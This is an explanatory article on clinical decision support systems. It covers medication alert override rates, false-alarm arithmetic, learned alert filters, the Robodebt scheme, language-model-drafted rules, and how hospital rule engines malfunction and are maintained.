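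Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the output for that particular patient before it reaches the patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, such as the 10% in Doctronic's plan, would not qualify, nor would letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. Even if a clinician reviews every output, the review doesn't count if they have too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the case.

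These categories apply less clearly to a hard stop. Cancelling a patient's metformin is plainly an action, but refusing a new order looks more like withholding one. Strom's trial suggests that regulators shouldn't assume such a refusal is harmless.

Liability would also depend on who controls the system. If a system acts before a clinician reviews the case, the draft treats whoever controls it as a health care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. That includes the developer and, as Nonalgorithmic points out, possibly a hospital that configures the system. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work*, the state aims to put responsibility "where the real decision was made". In a hybrid system, the responsible party could be the person who wrote the kidney rule, the company whose model read the eGFR, or the hospital that chose to let the rule act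 without human approval.

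## Alert fatigue and overrides

Suppose the hospital chose to warn rather than block. A clinician orders metformin for the patient with an eGFR of 27, an alert opens, and the clinician clicks "continue". The software logs an override, usually with the patient, drug, rule, time and response, and sometimes a reason the clinician picked from a menu. The entry doesn't include what the clinician knew or what later happened to the patient.

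Studies also differ in what they count as an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* at first counted an override only when the order went through unchanged. Many physicians withdrew an order after an alert and then entered it again, so the study began to count re-entering the same prescription within 48 hours as an override too. Logs can also overstate the number of overrides. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) sampled 300 logged overrides and found four in which someone had later cancelled the drug.

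A clinician can be right to override a warning, for example because they have a newer test result or are stopping one of two interacting drugs that same day. A high override rate could therefore mean that clinicians ignore good warnings or that they correctly ignore bad ones.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 orders with a rule for dangerous drug combinations, and 100 of the orders (1%) would endanger the patient. The rule catches 95 of those. It also fires on 5% of the 9,900 safe orders, which adds 495 alerts. Clinicians see 590 alerts, and only 95 of them (16%) are for dangerous orders.

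That 16% is the rule's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are true. If $p$ is the share of orders that are dangerous, $s$ is the share of dangerous orders that the rule catches (its sensitivity) and $f$ is the share of safe orders on which it fires, then:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16$$

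Making the rule sensitive enough to catch all 100 dangerous orders would raise the PPV only to 17%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 28%. Using the same rule on a group of patients in which 10% of orders are dangerous would raise it to 68%.

The engine applied the rule correctly in all 495 false alarms, since each order met the rule's conditions even though the patient wasn't in danger. A clinician who judged all 590 alerts perfectly would override 84% of them. Another who dismissed 84% at random would let through about 80 of the 95 dangerous orders. The log would show the same override rate for both, so someone would have to review the patients to tell the two clinicians apart.

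Real rules can do worse than this invented one. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013) compared dosing rules for patients with kidney failure to the judgement of hospital pharmacists on 5,006 prescription lines. The rules flagged 421 lines and the pharmacists flagged 37, with 27 in common. If the pharmacists were right every time, the rules had a PPV of 6.4% and missed ten of the 37 problems. The pharmacists probably overlooked some problems, so the true PPV may be higher.

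### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in a year, or 92%. In a third of these overrides, the physician promised to monitor the patient, and in 13% the physician gave no reason. This study didn't measure whether any patient was harmed.

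The highest override rate comes from a hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Researchers watching prescribers at work on three English cardiology wards saw them override 69% of 199 alerts (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

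In most of the studies in the 2020 review, reviewers also judged whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Their judgments depended heavily on the type of alert. The ranges below come from the review's study-by-study figures, which don't quite match the ranges in its abstract.

| What the alert concerned | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
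| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians seem to be right to override most allergy alerts. For alerts about drug interactions and kidney function, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies so widely that a hospital would have to review its own.

The reviewers were mostly pharmacists and physicians, who compared patients' charts with criteria the researchers had drawn up from guidelines and clinical experience. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. Poly and colleagues also warn that some studies reviewed only a very small share of the alerts and relied entirely on what the charts contained.

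### Two kinds of alert in the same clinics

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Experts had already removed many unimportant warnings from the system, but clinicians still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. A physician and a pharmacist judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate, based largely on how dangerous each drug combination was. This figure may not hold for clinicians who override alerts less often.

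An appropriate override often depended on a promise, such as ordering a blood test to watch for trouble. A pharmacist reviewed the charts for all 338 appropriate overrides to see whether clinicians had followed through, and a physician checked 80 of them. Clinicians had promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases but had done so in only 43. Counting every kind of promise, they had taken the necessary action in 214 cases, so only 43% of the 496 overrides were both appropriate and followed by the necessary action.

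Kidney alerts at the same practices over the same three years did much worse. Clinicians overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and Cho and colleagues judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Two-thirds of the sample came from the 25 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, but the appropriate share was only slightly higher among the other clinicians' overrides, at 31.6%. A researcher extracted the relevant details from each chart, and an attending physician reviewed the case using criteria that a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses had agreed on.

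Metformin was among the drugs that most often set off these alerts, and the reviewers accepted 36 of its 116 overrides (31%). Across all drugs, most of the accepted overrides involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a result close to the threshold. Clinicians usually chose the override reason "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", which can't apply to someone who has never taken it. The reviewers accepted only 2 of 43 overrides for new prescriptions, compared with 72 of 201 for renewals.

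The metformin alert fired when creatinine clearance, another estimate of kidney function, fell below 50 millilitres per minute. The label has since become more permissive, so some of the overrides the reviewers rejected might be acceptable today, although starting metformin at an eGFR of 27 would still be unacceptable.

### Harm after mistaken overrides

Five studies in the 2020 review looked for adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) after overrides, three in intensive care and two at teaching hospitals. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more of these events. In one of the intensive-care studies, pharmacists judged whether overrides were appropriate, and separate reviewers who didn't know those judgments looked for injuries. The reviewers found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 and zero.

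The study can't prove that the overrides caused the injuries. Clinicians may make more questionable decisions when patients are very ill, and those patients are more likely to be injured anyway. In 52 of the 56 events, the reviewers thought the drug was only a possible cause. But the sixfold difference suggests that the reviewers could, on average, tell dangerous overrides from harmless ones.

Serious harm also seems to be uncommon. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overrides. Most were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018), Légat, Van Laere and colleagues found only one study that had measured the results of overriding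 allergy alerts, and injuries were infrequent. Most of a hospital's effort to stop every override would therefore go to patients who were never in danger.

### Testing the causes of alert fatigue

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two processes. Clinicians may receive so many uninformative alerts that they can't pick out the important ones, or they may gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. A hospital could fix the first problem by removing alerts, but for the second it might do better to change how old alerts look.

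Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders for recommended care such as vaccinations.

With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any one of them, so an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The researchers found no such link for drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so the rate had almost no room to fall. Two earlier studies that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

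The evidence for repetition is somewhat stronger. About a third of drug alerts repeated a warning that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. For reminders, acceptance fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of alerts based on patients' genes, also found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert. This pattern may not be due to fatigue, since a clinician who has considered a warning and decided to continue the drug has little reason to reconsider it at every renewal.

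The New York study found little evidence that acceptance falls simply because clinicians get used to a reminder. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, acceptance fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

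The number of patients clinicians saw in a year didn't predict their acceptance of alerts either. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026), a randomised experiment with about 1,700 doctors in India, found that interaction warnings worked about equally well for doctors with heavy and light workloads. But hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed alert fatigue on time pressure, along with irrelevant and badly timed alerts. One interviewee described opening a chart with a specific goal and having no interest in an alert about something else. Time pressure could still matter, because a yearly patient count is a poor measure of how rushed someone is when an alert opens.

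Irrelevance is the most plausible cause and the hardest to test. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall that much without anybody paying more attention. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always overrode, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. Another study they cite avoids this problem by counting only inappropriate overrides of warfarin alerts. These were more common when more non-critical alerts appeared at the same time, which suggests that unimportant warnings distract from important ones.

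In the Alabama data, clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of alerts about milder ones, so severity made almost no difference. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for a drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

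### Reducing alerts with better rules

The easiest step is to switch off rules that almost never help. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, examined 11,350 highest-severity alerts at a hospital in Jeddah. Some treated ordinary saline, which is used to dilute many drugs, as part of an allergy. The researchers proposed refining 14 types of alert and switching off four, which they estimated would remove about 32% of the total. They didn't test whether patients would be equally safe with these changes.

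A rule can also use more facts about the patient. Naeem and colleagues cite a study of drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. When the rules accounted for each patient's risk, the number of alerts fell by 92.8%.

For allergy alerts, the most useful extra information may be whether the patient has taken the drug before. Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts on this basis. Suppressing 70% is risky because it includes alerts for patients who received the drug only before their allergy was recorded, and that dose may have caused the reaction. The 52% figure covers patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded, but even then, the administration record doesn't show whether they tolerated it.

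Another approach is to interrupt clinicians only for the most serious dangers. The Harvard practices used a three-tier system that blocked orders with life-threatening interactions, required a reason for orders with serious ones, and displayed lesser ones without interrupting.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the number of high-risk combinations they received fell by 12% to 14%. Patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly. This is the best evidence that a hospital can cut alerts safely, because the trial measured what patients received and not just how clinicians responded to alerts. However, four of the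 units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the benefit there may have come from having alerts at all.

Warnings that don't interrupt can work too. In the Indian experiment, doctors in one group saw a prompt on the prescribing screen whenever two drugs had a major interaction, and they could ignore it without clicking anything. They prescribed 8.6% fewer of these combinations than doctors who saw no prompts, which still left most of the dangerous combinations in place. Some removed a drug after seeing the prompt, and over time they also began to avoid the combinations in advance. Shao and colleagues found no sign that the prompts slowed doctors down. One of the three authors works for the company that runs the prescribing software. The experiment had no group with interruptive alerts, so it can't show which kind works better.

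A hospital could avoid many repeat alerts with another written rule. For example, if a clinician has overridden a kidney alert with a good reason, the engine could suppress that alert for the patient until a new eGFR arrives or the dose changes. The study of genetic alerts suggests a similar "snooze" of about a year after an override. For metformin, a year would be too long if the patient's kidneys were getting worse, so the rule should depend on the test result as well as the time elapsed.

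### Filtering alerts with learned models

Some hospitals now use learned models to decide which alerts are worth showing. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

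It's unclear whether the eightfold gain refers to total changes or changes per alert. If it is per alert, the system prompted only about 8% as many changes as the old rules did, because it issued so few alerts. That might still be worthwhile if the lost changes were unimportant, but someone would need to check. A model can also find dangers that no rule covers. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, the existing system would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, and reviewers considered 79.7% of a sample of the alerts clinically valid.

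*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports on MedGuard, which checks whether a patient's prescriptions match the recorded diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and physicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Accepting an alert could mean changing a prescription or just adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so this acceptance rate isn't comparable with how often alerts persuade doctors to give up a drug. The study also had no comparison group.

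Developers sometimes claim success by comparing their false alarm rates with published override rates. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% to 66% of its alerts were true, depending on their strength, and finds this compares favourably with override rates of 49% to 96% for drug alerts. The comparison assumes that overridden alerts are roughly the same as false alarms. At the Harvard practices, that assumption would have been wrong for about a third of the sampled overrides of interaction alerts and 70% of the sampled overrides of kidney alerts.

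People can also filter alerts. The system in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* sends its alerts to pharmacists, who decide which ones to pass on to physicians. Its PPV ranged from 13.6% to 57.1%, which would be tiresome for a busy prescriber but may be acceptable for a pharmacist whose job is to review prescriptions. The paper cites another system in which pharmacists raised the PPV from 20.1% to 71%. False alarms still take up the pharmacists' time, and a hospital would have to watch for fatigue among them.

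Any learned filter gains some control over a decision that the hospital meant to leave to rules. If the engine correctly returns "do not start" for metformin and the filter hides the alert, the clinician sees the same screen as if the rule had never fired. The patient then gets the drug, even though the rule's decision is on record.

The danger is greater when the filter learns from what clinicians do. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides because they contain information about what clinicians know, which is a reasonable view. But a model trained on the raw overrides from the Harvard kidney alerts would learn to hide warnings that clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss. Masud and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians in Alabama overrode most alerts out of habit. If so, a model trained on those responses would learn the habit too. Training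 on overrides that independent reviewers had judged would be safer, but much more expensive.

Some proposed systems would go further and change the patient data that the rules rely on. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that could suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after a patient had tolerated a related drug. A correct downgrade would prevent years of false alarms, but after a wrong one, no rule that relies on the allergy list would warn clinicians about the allergy in any later decision.

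A hospital can limit these risks by exempting its most serious rules from the filter and recording every alert the filter suppresses. Reviewers could then check a random sample of the suppressed alerts, as they do with overrides. If a written condition such as "no new eGFR since the last override" removes most of the unneeded alerts, the hospital doesn't need a learned filter for that rule.

### What an ignored rule is worth

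The share of dangerous orders that an alert prevents is the rule's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its true alerts that clinicians act on. In the invented example, the rule caught 95 of 100 dangerous orders. If clinicians act on one true alert in ten, the rule prevents 9.5 dangerous orders, and a rule that caught all 100 would prevent only 10. If clinicians acted on half of the true alerts, the same rule would prevent 47.5, so a hospital in this position should work on reducing false alarms instead of refining the rule's sensitivity.

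It could also remove the option to override, but the rule would then block 495 safe orders to stop 95 dangerous ones. Some patients whose orders were blocked would need their drug urgently, like the four whose delayed treatment ended the Philadelphia trial. A block makes more sense for a rule with few false alarms. For example, starting metformin at an eGFR below 30 always contradicts the label, provided the eGFR is right.

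In a hybrid system, the eGFR may be wrong because the language model extracted an outdated result. If the engine then refuses a drug that the patient could safely take, the clinician who has just seen the new result may be the only person able to notice the error, and the override may be the only trace of it. The hospital should store each override with its decision record, so that a reviewer can see whether the clinician rejected the rule or the fact the model extracted.

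## Writing rules and keeping them correct

Clinicians sometimes override an alert because the rule behind it is wrong, and someone then has to find and fix the mistake. A rule usually starts as a passage in a guideline, a law or a drug label. A specialist decides what the passage means, an engineer turns that reading into code, and testers run the code on example patients before the hospital releases it. The hospital has to revise the rule when the source changes, as the metformin label did in 2016, and retire it when nobody needs it any more. A mistake at any stage can affect every patient the rule covers.

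### Getting rules out of experts

Guidelines often leave out what every specialist already knows. Engineers call the work of drawing this out knowledge elicitation, and the builders of early expert systems found it very slow. Experienced doctors often recognise a dangerous case before they can explain why it is dangerous. If an engineer asks for a rule about metformin, a doctor might answer "not below an eGFR of 30" and leave out cases the engineer didn't ask about. For example, the same doctor would probably also withhold the drug from a patient with an eGFR of 50 who had been vomiting for two days, because dehydration can quickly damage the kidneys.

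Specific cases therefore work better than general questions. The engineer shows the expert a series of patients, compares the expert's answers with the draft rule's, and asks about every difference. Once the two agree on new cases, the rule is probably ready for testing, though an unusual patient may still reveal a missing condition.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports 68 malfunctions from 14 US healthcare sites. In 11, the design of the rule was wrong. For example, a specialist who wanted an alert for every patient on heparin, a blood thinner, listed the codes for only one form of the drug. In another 14, the design was right but an analyst built it incorrectly, for instance by entering the wrong age limits for a screening test. Dividing the work may contribute to such errors, because a condition can get lost whenever one group hands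 its work to another. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* (Zhou, Karipineni and colleagues, 2012) examines the tools that medical specialists, knowledge engineers and software engineers used to write rules at a Boston hospital network.

### Words that leave cases undecided

The metformin label gives a numeric cutoff for severe kidney impairment but not for liver disease. Many people with type 2 diabetes have some excess liver fat, and a doctor can decide that a mild case doesn't matter. A rule engine can make that decision only from a fact it can test.

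The rule writer could choose a cutoff, such as a liver enzyme at three times the normal limit. The rule would then apply the same way to every patient, but the number would come from the hospital, not the label. The engine could instead ask the clinician whether the liver disease is significant and store the answer. This leaves the judgement with someone who has seen the patient, but it adds a question to the screen, and two clinicians may answer it differently. A hybrid system could also let the language model answer from the notes, but that would hand part of the decision back to the model.

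Some provisions are open-ended on purpose. Simpson and colleagues note that UK nationality law includes discretionary waivers, which let officials deal with cases the drafters didn't foresee. A rule writer who replaces such a waiver with fixed conditions has changed the law. It would be safer for the rule to send these cases to an official.

### Moving judgement to the drafting stage

Choosing a liver cutoff is a human judgement, so critics can reasonably object that a rule engine only moves judgement from the clinician to the rule writer. The rule writer never meets the patient, and one bad choice can affect thousands of people.

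Simpson and colleagues largely accept this. They say their system moves uncertainty from the moment of decision, where nobody sees it, to the written specification, where people can audit it. A hospital can ask several specialists to review one liver cutoff before any patient depends on it, but it can't ask them to review every prescription. This is a good reply if the reviewers have the power to stop a bad rule. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, lawyers identified the problem before launch, but the government went ahead anyway.

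### Robodebt

Under Australian law, a person's welfare payment for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated process to recover supposed overpayments. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined the process, and the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the inquiry's report.

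The software compared the income a person had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a total for the whole year. If the figures didn't match, it prompted the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or only confirmed the total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It recorded an overpayment for any fortnight in which this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit.

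Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of full-time work. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Averaging gives her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 150 (an invented rate), the software would calculate this debt:

$$13 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{13{,}000}{26} - 150\right) = 2{,}275$$

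She actually owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't.

Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Staff had also reviewed the most suspicious files by hand, about 20,000 a year. Robodebt targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with minimal staff involvement. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the others had probably moved house or stopped checking their government account, but the software used the average when they didn't respond. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

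In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated.

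The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a 1.2 billion dollar settlement followed in 2020.

Replaying one of these decisions would have produced the same debt every time. The tax data could also be accurate, since the student did earn 13,000 dollars that year. The rule was wrong because it treated annual income as evidence of fortnightly income.

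Robodebt is also evidence for one advantage of written rules. The lawyers could identify the problem from a description of the method, whereas a learned model might have relied on the same assumption without anyone being able to find it. But this advantage helps little if the people who can read the rules have reasons to keep quiet. The inquiry recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions available to independent experts, and asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle.

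### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can now do much of the drafting. In the system Simpson and colleagues built, each passage of the source law has a reference tag, and the model must cite a tag for every rule it writes. Software checks that the cited passage exists and stores a quotation from it. Experts write test cases that cover ordinary and unusual applicants, and the rules must pass these tests before release. People can also review the rules, but the tests are the main safeguard.

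A citation helps a reviewer find the source passage, but the rule may still misstate that passage. If the model gives no valid citation, the software searches for the most similar passage and could attach a real source to a rule the model invented. The tests can also miss errors, because an expert who misunderstands a clause will write the wrong expected answer.

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many drafted rules pass automatic checks. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write short Python rules that predict which startup founders will succeed, such as "attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public". The software discarded rules that didn't compile and ran the rest on 4,500 founders. To pass, a rule had to match between 1% and 50% of the founders, and those it matched had to succeed significantly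 more often than average.

Typically, 60% to 70% of the 30 rules in each round passed. When the researchers asked for 50 rules at once, only 40% passed, which left about 20 usable rules, almost the same number as before. A worthless rule had roughly a one-in-20 chance of passing the significance test. Even with the rules combined, only 37.5% of the founders the system picked were successful, though this was well above the 9% average.

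These checks don't work for metformin, because a rule based on the label has to match the label, and no table of past outcomes can confirm that it does. Small test sets also miss errors, as they did with Zhong and colleagues' steroid calculator. A program that passes eight random tests could still be wrong in up to 31% of cases, at 95% confidence. Testers would do better to deliberately choose awkward cases, such as an eGFR of exactly 45 or two drugs with similar names.

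Models can also help people repair rules that contradict each other. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives the example of a care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of detecting a fall, but another forbids the call during those two minutes if the emergency level is low. A checking program finds the contradiction but reports it as a string of events and clock ticks, which the lawyers and ethicists who write such rules can't easily read. A language model translates the report into plain English and suggests two fixes.

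In a small trial, two groups of experts each tried to repair one set of rules with the model's help and another without it. Each group fixed all four problems within the 25-minute limit with the model and two without it. Some of the model's suggestions contained syntax errors. The bigger risk is that an edit can pass the checker and still be wrong. For example, deleting the rule about calling for help would remove the contradiction, but the system would then fail to call for help for the person on the floor.

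None of these studies had people and models write the same rules, so they can't show which makes more mistakes. People clearly make many: 25 of the 68 malfunctions in the US collection came from errors in design or construction. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably write cleaner code than GPT-5.2 did, but a clinician would still have to decide how to handle gaps in the label.

### Rules that stop working

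A correct rule can fail later without anybody editing it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts from each alert's usual rate. The number of patients affected was lower than the number of alerts, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

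| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade introduced a bug | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
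| Blood-thinning drugs for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

Amiodarone treats an irregular heartbeat but can damage the thyroid, so the rule reminded clinicians to order a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009, the drug's code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued, and new patients weren't due a reminder for a year. The number of alerts fell so gradually that nobody noticed until February 2013, when a researcher tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear.

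The lead alert stopped working because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking without filling in the values, so no child could meet them. The person may have opened the wrong rule. Someone later removed the conditions, and the alert had been working again for some time before the researchers found the gap on a graph.

Clinicians were much quicker to notice the failures that produced wrong recommendations. After the software upgrade, one two-month-old boy's record showed recommendations for a mammogram and a Pap smear, and users complained immediately.

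The metformin rules could fail unnoticed, as the amiodarone alert did. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting eGFR under a new code and nobody updates the rules. The engine would keep using each patient's last result under the old code until that result was a year old. If the change happened in the autumn, the engine would use the March result of 52 instead of the December result of 27 and approve the drug, even with no language model involved.

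### How common these failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to answer.

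Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for failures by examining five years of alert counts for 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. They found 21 suspicious patterns. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations and nine remained unexplained. Nobody at the hospital had noticed any of the four malfunctions. In one, staff had forgotten for two winters to switch on a flu vaccination alert.

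From these results, they estimate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts will have one or two malfunctions a year. The figure would more than triple if all nine unexplained patterns were also malfunctions. This method misses most rules that were wrong from their first day, because those rules have no normal period for comparison. In the 68-case collection, more than half of the rules had never worked correctly.

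### Finding failures sooner

Users reported 37 of those 68 malfunctions. Of all 68, 33 involved rules that fired when they shouldn't have, and 18 involved rules that failed to fire. The true share of failures to fire is probably higher, because clinicians notice a foolish alert more easily than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that checked imaging orders stopped returning results for four days, and nobody complained. The hospital found out only because monitoring software detected a drop from over 1,000 alerts a day to zero.

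Such monitoring produces false alarms. Kassakian and colleagues tested control charts, which flag a count that moves too far from its usual range. The charts caught 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns they could be used on, but also flagged 44 rules that looked normal to the expert. Override comments can also help find errors. In one case, clinicians kept typing that the patient had already received insulin, which led a researcher to a mistake in the rule's logic.

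A hospital can also test its rules in the live system. Every morning, software could order metformin for a fictional patient with an eGFR of 27 and raise an alarm if the engine allowed the order. The test has to enter a new order and laboratory result each time, because a test that reused a stored patient would have kept amiodarone's old code and continued to pass. Some organisations forbid testing in the live system, even though seven of the 68 malfunctions arose when staff moved rules from one system to another, such as from testing to live use.

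### Revising and retiring rules

At Brigham and Women's, staff were supposed to record every rule change by hand in a separate database. The database contained no changes to the lead rule after 2006. There was also an automatic log, but a bug had made it unreliable, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule. Rule software should therefore save each version automatically and record who changed it and why.

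Even recording the version of the rules wouldn't have explained the amiodarone failure, because the text of the rule never changed. A decision record also needs the versions of the drug codes, measurement units and outside services. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more failures involving the recorded route of a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin. Rules often misfired because their lists included routes that don't carry the drug into the bloodstream.

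Before releasing a revision, an engineer can use a constraint solver to find every kind of patient $x$ for whom the old and new rules disagree:

$$R_{\text{old}}(x) \neq R_{\text{new}}(x)$$

Suppose the hospital lowers the upper limit in N3 from 45 to 40. The solver should return only new patients with an eGFR of at least 40 but below 45. Any other patient in the results would mean the change had a side effect. In one of the 68 malfunctions, someone corrected a list of heart disease codes to repair one rule and broke another rule that used the same list.

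Retiring a rule also takes care, because a rule that has stopped firing may still be needed. At the Oregon hospital, one alert reminded staff to record cancer patients' heights, because many chemotherapy doses depend on body size. It stopped firing after the software no longer listed the clinic it covered. If the same patients were now attending under another clinic's name, they still needed the check.

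### The cost of rules and the cost of re-testing a model

None of these studies measured the cost of maintaining rules, but much of it is clearly staff time. Re-testing a model can be cheap. GPT-5.4 cost 2 cents per case in the tests by Simpson and colleagues, so running the 30,000 cases needed to demonstrate an error rate below one in 10,000 would cost about 600 US dollars. The expensive part is establishing the correct answer for each case. The hospital could reuse the answers for each new model, but it would have to revise them whenever the guideline changed. The cheapest way to produce them would be to run a rule engine, but then the hospital would still have to maintain the rules.

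A rule change is easier to check than a model change because engineers can see the edit and work out which patients it affects. Nobody can tell in advance which answers a model change will alter, so the hospital has to repeat the whole test, and it may not learn that the model has changed.

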